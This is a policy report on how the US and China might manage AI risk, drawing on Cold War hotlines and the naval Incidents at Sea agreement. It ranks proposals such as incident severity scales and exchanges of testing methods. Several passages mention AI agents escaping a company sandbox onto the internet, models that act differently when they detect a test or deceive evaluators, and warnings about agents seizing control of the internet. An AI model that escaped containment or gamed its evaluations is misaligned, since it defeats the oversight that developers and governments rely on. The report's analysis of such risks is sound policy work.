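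Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson responded by moving an American fleet closer to Syria. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) gives other examples of leaders using the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger sent a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter said he had used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

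Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor place to negotiate, because leaders can answer each other before their embassies and intelligence services have anything to report. On 10 June, for example, a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out over lunch how Washington would respond if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had settled the matter before the lunch.

### Notices of accidents and missile tests

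The 1971 accidents agreement requires each government to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The best-known such warning came in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire in the Atlantic. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination.

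The 1971 agreement may not be why Moscow disclosed the fire. Gorbachev had political reasons to be open, and the accident may not have met the agreement's threshold for notification. Six months earlier, Moscow had said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station until Sweden detected the radiation. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1986). The National Security Archive (2016), which published the Soviet leadership's discussion of the fire, also points to the summit that Reagan and Gorbachev were about to attend.

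The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine messages. They exchange the notices that arms agreements require, including those for tests of long-range missiles under the 1988 agreement. That agreement has only six short articles, and according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), neither side has reported a disruption since it took effect. Russia also warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, when relations were extremely bad. In 2013 the two governments added cyber incidents to the centres' work, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

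A launch notice is useful only if it reaches radar crews. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data on missile launches day and night. It never opened, because the governments disagreed about money, legal liability, taxes and missile defence. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements have lasted, while intrusive ones have usually failed.

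### Incidents at Sea

By the 1960s the Soviet Union was building an ocean-going navy, and its ships increasingly met American ones. Crews on both sides harassed each other by pushing against other ships, disrupting exercises and shining bright lights at the bridge to blind the people steering. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying very low over the aircraft carrier USS Essex off Norway. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

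Once the talks began, naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention. The secretary of the US Navy and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side may build or where on the high seas they may sail. It tells crews how to behave when they meet:

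- Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not manoeuvre in ways that disrupt the other side's formation.
- Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance from the vessels they are watching.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side.
- Each navy must give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Captains also received a table of short signals that let them communicate without a shared language. One captain could tell another that an aircraft launch was about to begin, or ask whether the other had understood a message.

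After a dangerous encounter, the two navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow. In 1973 the governments extended the agreement's protection to non-military ships. Officers have met every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014 to review the agreement and suggest improvements, including during the crises over Afghanistan and nuclear missiles in the early 1980s.

The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it, including some who might have to enforce it. An admiral who heard a valid complaint could give the captain new orders, and he had a reason to, since a collision could kill his own sailors. Diplomats would have had to ask another ministry to act, and might have dropped the complaint in exchange for something unrelated.

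The figure that best supports the agreement comes from Pedrozo (2012), who writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Both numbers are round and probably approximate, and they depend on what captains considered worth reporting. They also count a light bump the same as a near-disaster. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving at the time, which could account for some of the fall. A fairer test would compare American and British encounters with the Soviet navy, because Britain had no such agreement with the Soviet Union until 1986. The best evidence that the agreement was useful is that both navies have kept it for more than 50 years.

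The agreement did not prevent every collision. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately struck two American warships in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and the agreement covers only the high seas. Rules of conduct can stop crews from being reckless, but they are much less useful when a government has ordered the collision to defend a territorial claim. Most dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces involve claims of this kind.

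### The US–China record

China refused to negotiate an agreement modelled on Incidents at Sea, saying it would imply that they were enemies. Instead, in January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which obliges them to hold regular meetings on safety at sea but sets no rules of conduct. They also set up a hotline between their presidents that year.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged surveillance plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats struggled to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, long after the crisis was over.

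The defence telephone link of 2008 was meant to improve communication between the US and Chinese defence ministries, but a side that wants to talk must give 48 hours' notice except in an emergency. China first initiated a call in 2019, according to Alberque and colleagues.

The US and Chinese militaries came closer to the US–Soviet model in 2014, after Xi proposed new confidence-building measures. They signed two memoranda, one on safe behaviour at sea and one on giving notice of major military activities. They extended the first to aircraft in 2015. Neither memorandum is binding, and the one on notice only sets up a framework for voluntary notices. When the United States tried to apply the safety rules in the South China Sea, China replied that they did not cover waters where it claims sovereignty.

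In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China broke off most military talks. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for it. Senior contacts resumed after the Woodside summit in November 2023. Talks on maritime safety and defence policy restarted in 2024, and a working group on crisis communications met that October.

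In a report quoted by Alberque and colleagues, the Pentagon accuses China of using military contacts "to punish or reward the United States". China's conduct in 2022 and 2023 fits that description. Washington also contributed to the break in contacts. Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023, was under American sanctions, which Beijing gave as a reason for refusing a meeting between him and Austin that June.

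China is willing to give notice of some missile launches. It has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in September 2024 it informed the United States and several other countries before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. But it has avoided a standing agreement with the United States, perhaps because American intelligence would learn from advance notice when to watch.

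### A safety device or a licence

American officials see a hotline as a safety device. US and Chinese ships and aircraft will encounter each other even when relations are poor, so both sides need a way to explain an accident.

Chinese officials tend to think that the encounters themselves are the problem. In their view, there would be few accidents if the United States stopped sending surveillance planes close to China's coast, and a hotline that made the flights safer would encourage more of them. China's 2025 white paper on arms control criticises "inciting confrontation and creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, China harasses American ships and aircraft to raise the cost and risk of their operations. If that is its aim, China has little reason to make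 the encounters safer.

The Chinese argument is coherent, but there is little evidence that danger keeps American forces away. American surveillance flights continued after the 2001 collision that killed a Chinese pilot. Chinese officers also need the party's approval before they can discuss anything substantive on a hotline call.

Moscow accepted rules at sea partly because it stood to gain from them, since its navy sailed all over the world and watched American ships as closely as they watched Soviet ones. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes such an agreement with Beijing, contrasts this with China, whose navy long stayed closer to home. The article also argues that new rules are unnecessary because international regulations on collisions already exist. China's interest in shared rules may grow as its fleet meets other navies farther from its own coast.

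### Where the comparison with AI holds

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the think tank CNAS, American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed applying the naval model to AI. Their International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would set rules for how drones and other autonomous military systems behave near another country's forces. Governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and let their officers ask questions, perhaps over a hotline.

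Horowitz and Scharre argue that such rules would be easier to check than most limits on AI, because other countries can watch how a drone behaves even if they cannot inspect its software. They prefer rules that a country would harm itself by breaking. If every navy announced that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, a navy that broke the rule would invite return fire. But they warn that such rules fail when countries gain an advantage by breaking them. In the First World War, the old rules on attacking merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to gunfire, so they began sinking ships without warning.

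In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the Incidents at Sea agreement as a model. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether a similar agreement was feasible, and a workshop that brought together military officers, officials and AI companies. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) covers confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Washington and Beijing have not announced an AI agreement modeled on Incidents at Sea.

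The naval model suits military drones because armed forces own them and can change their orders. It fits much less well when a company's AI agent escapes onto the internet, because no American official commands OpenAI's agents the way an admiral commands a ship. A yearly review of AI incidents would therefore need to include company engineers, as well as regulators who could order changes.

Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to attribute than military ones. A warship flies a flag, and satellites can detect where a missile was launched. In June 1967 Egypt accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack. Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American planes had taken part, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. A country harmed by an escaped AI agent may be able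 to trace it only to rented computers in a third country, and has no similar way to check the other government's explanation.

AI incidents can also unfold faster than the Cold War ones. The hotline's designers wanted written messages to slow leaders down, and on 6 June 1967 Johnson took about five hours to answer Kosygin. The submarine that caught fire in 1986 stayed afloat for three days. An AI agent can copy a hospital's records in minutes, so a message between governments will often come too late to prevent the damage. It could still arrive in time to affect any decision about retaliation, which people would probably make over hours or days. The launch notices of 1988 have no direct equivalent for accidents, because nobody knows the date of an accident in advance, but a government could know when a laboratory planned a dangerous test.

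The United States and China have unequal AI capabilities, and the Cold War record on whether unequal powers can reach such agreements is mixed. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. The agreements that required more openness or restraint came in the 1970s and 1980s, after Moscow had largely caught up. A country that is behind may fear that detailed notices will expose its weaknesses, as Beijing seems to fear with missile tests. But warnings of AI accidents might initially come mostly from the stronger side, as the American escapes of 2026 suggest. That should make an AI channel more attractive to Beijing than a naval hotline, unless Chinese officials decide that it lets American companies take risks and apologise afterwards.

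## Proposed next agreements and how feasible they are

Analysts and officials in both countries have proposed further agreements on AI, from a shared definition of an AI incident to a joint slowdown in development. Proposals for the two governments to exchange information could succeed soonest. Under the most ambitious proposals, each government would restrain its own developers, which neither has agreed to do in a deal with the other.

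### Five tests

Five questions help to separate the realistic proposals from the rest:

- Does either government need to verify that the other has complied?
- Would they have to reveal secrets to carry it out?
- Does it limit what developers or armed forces can build or use?
- Does it need a new law in either country?
- Would it serve both sides even if they trusted each other very little?

Limits on AI capabilities usually need verification because a government could gain a lead by cheating on them. It would gain much less by contributing dishonestly to an exchange of safety methods.

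The test on secrets is the hardest to apply, because a safety method can also be useful to a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers. Joint work might speed up AI development everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It might also expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

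The researchers judge that research on ways to verify claims about AI and written protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know, are easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other areas. They rate shared computing infrastructure and model testing as harder. They based these ratings on reasoning about the technology rather than trials of cooperation, and they did not compare the benefits of each area.

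### A common scale for incidents

Several Chinese proposals start with definitions. Yuyuan Tantian proposes three directions for the dialogue, the first of which is a shared severity scale, according to 华尔街见闻. Sun Bingyan, of the University of International Relations in Beijing, told ifeng that the governments should settle which problems are safety risks, which belong to rules on research and development, and which events they must report to each other promptly.

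Liu Chong of CICIR, a Beijing think tank linked to China's state security ministry, wants a "common language" for AI risk. It would define how much independent action makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. He doubts that fixed red lines would suit a technology that changes so fast, and prefers levels of response that the governments can adjust. He thinks they could do this without sharing model parameters or adopting the same industrial policy.

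At a Brookings discussion on 6 October, Kyle Chan suggested starting with what he called "selective sharing". According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. Officials could, for example, separately rate the Hugging Face attack, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics and a dozen smaller cases, then discuss any they rated differently.

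There is a precedent in nuclear energy, where countries have rated accidents on a common scale of one to seven since 1990. Each country rates its own accidents. The scale gives officials and the public a quick idea of how serious an accident is, but the first rating can be far too low. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at four and took a month to raise it to seven. An AI scale would have the same weakness, since a laboratory may not know for days what its agent has done.

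Around the start of September, a post from China's state broadcaster asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends taking up that request and agreeing on a narrow definition first. The main objection is that definitions are political, since Beijing could use the distinction to keep distillation and open-weight models off the agenda, while Washington could call both security threats.

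Even so, a severity scale does well on all five tests. It limits nothing and requires no inspections, and officials can build it from public cases. Only a duty on companies to report incidents would need new law. The governments would do better to leave Liu's question about when to stop training out of the first version, because an answer would be an agreement on pacing.

### A written version of the Shenzhen understanding

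The evidence for Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is currently Bessent's account. The simplest next step would be for both governments to publish the same sentence describing it, as they did with the nuclear pledge in Lima. The narrowest of Bessent's wordings, which covers only the launch of major operations, is probably the easiest for both armed forces to accept. The Straits Times reports that Bessent called the understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, so the White House has some reason to want it in writing.

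Defence officials would then have to define "major" and "involved". They could start with concrete scenarios, which Kitsch Liao told VOA are still missing. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, has proposed that the two countries cooperate on exercises that work through extreme AI risks. She was writing about AI risk in general, but the method would suit military cases. Officers from both countries could take an invented incident, such as a drone losing its radio link near missile launchers, and explain when each side's rules require a person to decide.

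Critics can fairly say that a vague sentence would change nothing, and that trying to define it might reveal that the two leaders had agreed on very little. The exercises could also expose secrets, since an honest answer about the drone would tell the other side how to confuse it. Officers could avoid that by discussing rules instead of real weapons.

A matching sentence needs no new law and, like the nuclear pledge, could go ahead without verification. Neither government would give up a weapon, so neither would be relying on the other's restraint. Detailed definitions would take longer and would need the two armed forces to join the talks, since they could limit how each side uses its drones.

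### Extending the nuclear pledge

The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could extend it to require human control over the warning systems that inform that decision, as American policy already does. They could start with a modest rule, such as requiring that officers always have a source of warning data that has not passed through an AI system.

China declined the broader wording in Seoul in 2024, and the two countries have no nuclear talks in which to raise it again. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that formal talks resumed briefly and then stalled, and that the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 500 in 2023. A country expanding its arsenal this way has little desire to describe its new warning systems to the rival they monitor. Neither side could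 check the other's software.

Keeping the Lima wording and bringing in more countries would be easier. In January 2022, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They could issue a similar statement that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have already promised more than that.

Russia is the main obstacle, since it has opposed similar language in international bodies. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November, which at least offers a new setting for raising the issue. Frudd reports that nuclear weapons came up during the trip, but it is not publicly known whether AI was part of that conversation. Because the war in Ukraine is still damaging relations among the five countries, a joint statement is more likely in a few years than within the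 next year.

### Exchanging methods for testing models

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argued in May that the two countries should start by exchanging testing methods, as Bessent now expects them to do. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests that officials compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. He thinks the conversation has become possible because China now does comparable work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's.

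Bucknall and colleagues, however, put model testing among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, with good reason. To learn how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so are useful to any developer. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, markedly improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A malicious developer could also use a score for a dangerous ability as a target. Singer therefore wants both sides to withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

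Some useful topics remain after those exclusions. At the October discussion, Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, suggested tests for loss of control and ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, since a model that behaves well only during tests will pass an ordinary one. He also asked how developers can build sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that actually contain their models.

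These subjects fit the research on cooperation between rivals quite well. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on evaluations of the systems that monitor and control AI is less risky than cooperating on evaluations of the models themselves. American laboratories also have recent failures they could describe. The Center for American Progress proposes that Washington begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let Chinese officials ask questions. Explaining how the agents escaped their sandbox could help someone attack a similar one, so OpenAI would need to fix the weakness first.

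Writing for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander advise against treating any of this as a bargain. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government explains what it does about a risk and neither makes its own safety work conditional on the other's. That suits two countries with little trust, because neither loses anything if the other shares nothing useful. But it also gives delegations little reason to contribute, and support in Washington would soon run out if Chinese officials only listened for the first few meetings.

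American politics may be the larger difficulty. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Members of Congress will ask why officials should share testing methods with a country whose companies the US government accuses of theft. Singer suggests involving American developers, who can tell when a question touches on their trade secrets, though they also have an interest in exaggerating how many questions do.

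The Center for American Progress goes further, proposing that both countries publish their latest research on AI alignment. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the methods to make their own models safer. That argument holds for some methods, but others also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training on human feedback improved both the behaviour and the performance of chatbots. A promise to publish everything is therefore unlikely, but researchers already commonly publish selected methods.

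### Contact between safety and standards bodies

Between ministers' meetings, someone has to carry out such an exchange. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. China has several candidates, including the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the standards committee TC260.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that limited bureaucratic capacity may hold back the talks sooner than mistrust does. Neither country has a fully mature system for governing AI safety, and agencies on both sides have overlapping powers. A Chinese official who wants to discuss a test may need approval from three ministries, and their American counterpart may not know which ministry will carry out what they agree.

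American and Chinese scientists have cooperated more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues found that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, so there are fewer joint papers than these rankings suggest.

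The official bodies could each name a contact, then run the same public test on the same open-weight model and compare results. Both can already download the model and read the questions, so neither would reveal anything. If one body found the model much more dangerous than the other did, they would learn that their methods differed before they had to rely on them in a real dispute. Testing closed models together, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, would require far more trust.

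Beijing may see CAISI as part of the competition, because its official tasks include looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI. American law allows some contact, since export controls do not generally cover published information, but private technical help to a Chinese institution could need a licence. The two countries' science agreement offers little help, because they restricted it to basic research when they renewed it in December 2024.

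Yuyuan Tantian's third direction is to place AI within a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries are heard. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the existing network of AI safety institutes left China out. They can imagine the bilateral talks growing into a network of specialists from many countries, provided it has no regulatory power. Beijing would like such a forum to write rules, but Washington would not, so the two governments would need to get used to working together before they could agree on its purpose.

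### Minimum duties before release

An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

China's security reviews for public AI services already impose a duty of this kind. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can also inspect a company's training data and algorithms. These duties apply only to companies that offer a public service, so a company that used a powerful model only internally could fall outside them, even though that model could still escape the company's control.

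American duties are mostly voluntary at the federal level, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the market. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's current practice as effectively a secret licensing system, and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models.

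In a joint arrangement, each government could promise to make its own developers delay a model's release until they had dealt with any serious danger that testing revealed. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes a stricter version, in which every model would need a safety certificate. Washington could enforce this requirement on Chinese open models through the cloud companies and websites that distribute them, and China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

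Beijing would almost certainly reject an arrangement that let American officials certify Chinese models. In the state broadcaster's post, it also demanded that the United States, before asking China to restrict releases, prove that its rules bind its own companies and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers that demand mostly met, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because a single state's law that has yet to take effect and an unpublished federal process would not persuade a sceptical negotiator.

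Duties that developers must meet before release would put few secrets at risk, because each government would examine only its own companies. They would mildly limit what developers can release, and each side would want some evidence that the other enforced them. To make them last, the United States would need a law from Congress, and Trump opposes anything that resembles heavy regulation. They are realistic at a later stage, especially if Congress acts for domestic reasons.

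### Limits on AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does much of the work of building better AI, which then does the next round faster. The fear is that people would be unable to test each new system before the next one arrived. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing jointly proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

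China's TC260 has since addressed this concern. According to The Indian Express, its latest framework lists self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments as risks. The framework calls for developers to check safety during training but does not give outside evaluators a right to stay in the laboratory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed such a right for American laboratories, under which an independent evaluator would have continuing access to the training process, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities.

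A shared limit could combine the two approaches. Both governments would define how much of the research AI may do without a person's approval, and evaluators in each laboratory would report when a developer exceeded that limit.

Nobody outside a company could see it violate a limit on self-improvement, because the work happens on the company's own computers, in code that looks much like ordinary research. A Chinese evaluator would answer to Beijing and an American one to Washington or to the company, so each government would have to take the other's word on the subject where cheating would bring the greatest advantage. Letting in foreign evaluators would solve this but expose the industry's most valuable secrets. The limit would also bind American laboratories first, since they are ahead.

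### Coordinated pacing

Pacing would slow frontier development as a whole, not just self-improvement, so that safety work could keep up. The Center for American Progress wants the two presidents to endorse the effort in a joint statement and a working group to meet regularly on it. Officials, scientists, companies and outside safety groups from both countries would explain how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow risky work. The group would not set any caps at first.

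Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees some hope in this, because his reason depends on what China does, so a Chinese offer to pause might change his mind. It concedes that he may simply not want to pause. China has made no such offer in public.

Chris McGuire has suggested that the talks aim for safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that this turns the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation before the two sides trust each other enough for one. They also think red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, which Paul Triolo has proposed as part of a crisis mechanism, are too ambitious for the next phase.

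Washington would also have trouble offering Beijing anything in return. China wants chips, and Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. His position is understandable, because China could use the chips at once while the promises would be hard to check. But rejecting such deals would take away the one concession that might interest Beijing in a slowdown.

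Most analysts who follow the talks have ruled out a treaty for now. Kyle Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that a grand bargain or "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework and said, "The short answer is no." China Daily reports that he cited the two countries' different views of the risk and a lack of data. Nuclear negotiators could count missiles, but experts still disagree about how to measure the danger of a single model. Lewis thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

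The two countries could study how to verify pacing. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the safer subjects for joint research, because confirming a claim both sides already know about need not reveal anything new. Scientists could look for ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, or that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. But one side might plant a flaw that let it fake compliance, and inspectors in a data centre would see its security systems. The researchers suggest developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

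A Cold War treaty suggests that rivals can work out how to verify an agreement, but that doing so can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it did not take effect for years, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988 their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Methods for verifying AI agreements are much less mature than seismology was then.

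### Which proposals could come first

The ranking below covers the year starting in December 2026 and assumes the dialogue resumes. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". The first three proposals in the table would add practical tasks to that conversation.

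| Proposal | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident definitions and severity levels | Possible within a year | Officials can use public cases; no inspections, limits or new law |
| Exchange of testing methods | Possible within a year | Bessent expects it, and each side can withhold sensitive details |
| Contact between safety and standards bodies | Possible within a year | Cheap and reversible, though agencies on both sides are poorly prepared |
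| One written sentence on human control of military AI | Possible within a year | The leaders reportedly agree, and the Lima pledge offers a model |
| Definitions of "major" and "involved" | Possible later | The armed forces must take part, and precise terms could limit their drones |
| Lima pledge joined by other nuclear states | Possible later | Britain and France already go further, but Russia has opposed similar language |
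| Minimum duties before release | Possible later | Each country can act alone, but lasting American duties need Congress |
| Joint research on verification | Possible later | Relatively safe for rivals, but it needs working contact between technical bodies |
| Wider forum with other countries | Possible later | Beijing wants it to write rules and Washington does not |
| Nuclear pledge extended to warning systems | Blocked at present | China declined this wording in 2024, and there are no nuclear talks |
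| Shared limits on AI that improves itself | Blocked at present | Violations would be hidden inside laboratories, and cheating would pay |
| Coordinated pacing | Blocked at present | Washington rejects a pause, China has not offered one, and neither could verify it |
| Arms-control treaty on AI | Blocked at present | The two sides lack trust, agreed measurements and a bargain both would accept |

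## Whether the talks are worth pursuing

Very few people who follow the talks want the two governments to stop speaking about AI, but they disagree about what the talks can achieve and what their drawbacks are. The evidence best supports modest talks in which neither side makes concessions to get the other to take part. Such talks have changed very little so far, but they require little from either government, and an AI accident that one side mistook for an attack could be disastrous.

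### Four views

People who call the talks necessary point out that AI risks cross borders. Singer argues that neither government can contain some kinds of misuse alone, because a model built in either country can do harm anywhere. The damage would also spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who think a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as badly as the COVID pandemic did. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to keep China behind, wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

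China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also holds this view. In an interview published on 30 September and quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. The argument is right about how far harm can spread, but it doesn't show that talks would reduce the danger. Each country could also do a great deal alone by testing its own models and repairing its own networks.

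Others expect less from the talks but still think they are useful. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told the October panel reported by China Daily that the best near-term result might be "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) suggests judging success by whether each side learns enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion no longer serves as an excuse for recklessness. The Fudan University researchers Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi argue that communication is worth more as a procedure when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing.

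Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, makes the most developed American case that talks could do harm. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing wants a dialogue mainly to get American technology, and that it fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with AI. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If these strategists are typical, Washington could lose by loosening chip controls to keep Beijing in the talks. This worry is not confined to conservatives. *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, also opposes trading chips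 for short-term deals. McGuire would still hold the talks, but he would limit them to safety and tighten export controls at the same time.

Some Chinese commentators fear instead that talks will help the United States stay ahead. Before the September session, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

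The fourth group thinks that talks without binding limits are too weak to matter. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. In China, the computer scientist Andrew Yao signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The group's best argument is that AI may advance too quickly for the talks to keep up. The Korea Times reports that Amodei warned in September that, without a slowdown, large groups of agents might be capable of seizing control of the internet in six to 12 months. If he is roughly right, a dialogue that meets twice a year might hold only one or two sessions before then. But neither government is offering binding limits, so for now the alternative to weak talks is no talks, which is a reason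 to hold them even if they are inadequate.

### How much more the relationship can bear

McGuire thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, and he bases this on how small the American lead is. VOA reports that he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, and that this makes any talks on cooperation harder.

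McGuire's article gives three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire prefers the third option, which is for Washington to widen its lead. He thinks much tighter chip controls could stretch the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on both countries, and would expect Washington to detect any cheating.

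Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, reply that McGuire has the wrong goal. They argue that the talks can succeed without Beijing accepting any limit if each side only explains what it is doing about a risk. Singer thinks more is possible than in 2024 because China has begun its own testing for extreme risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expects no breakthrough but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. A conservative column in Townhall (2026) shares McGuire's belief in leverage but is more optimistic, arguing that Geneva produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then, but that it does now.

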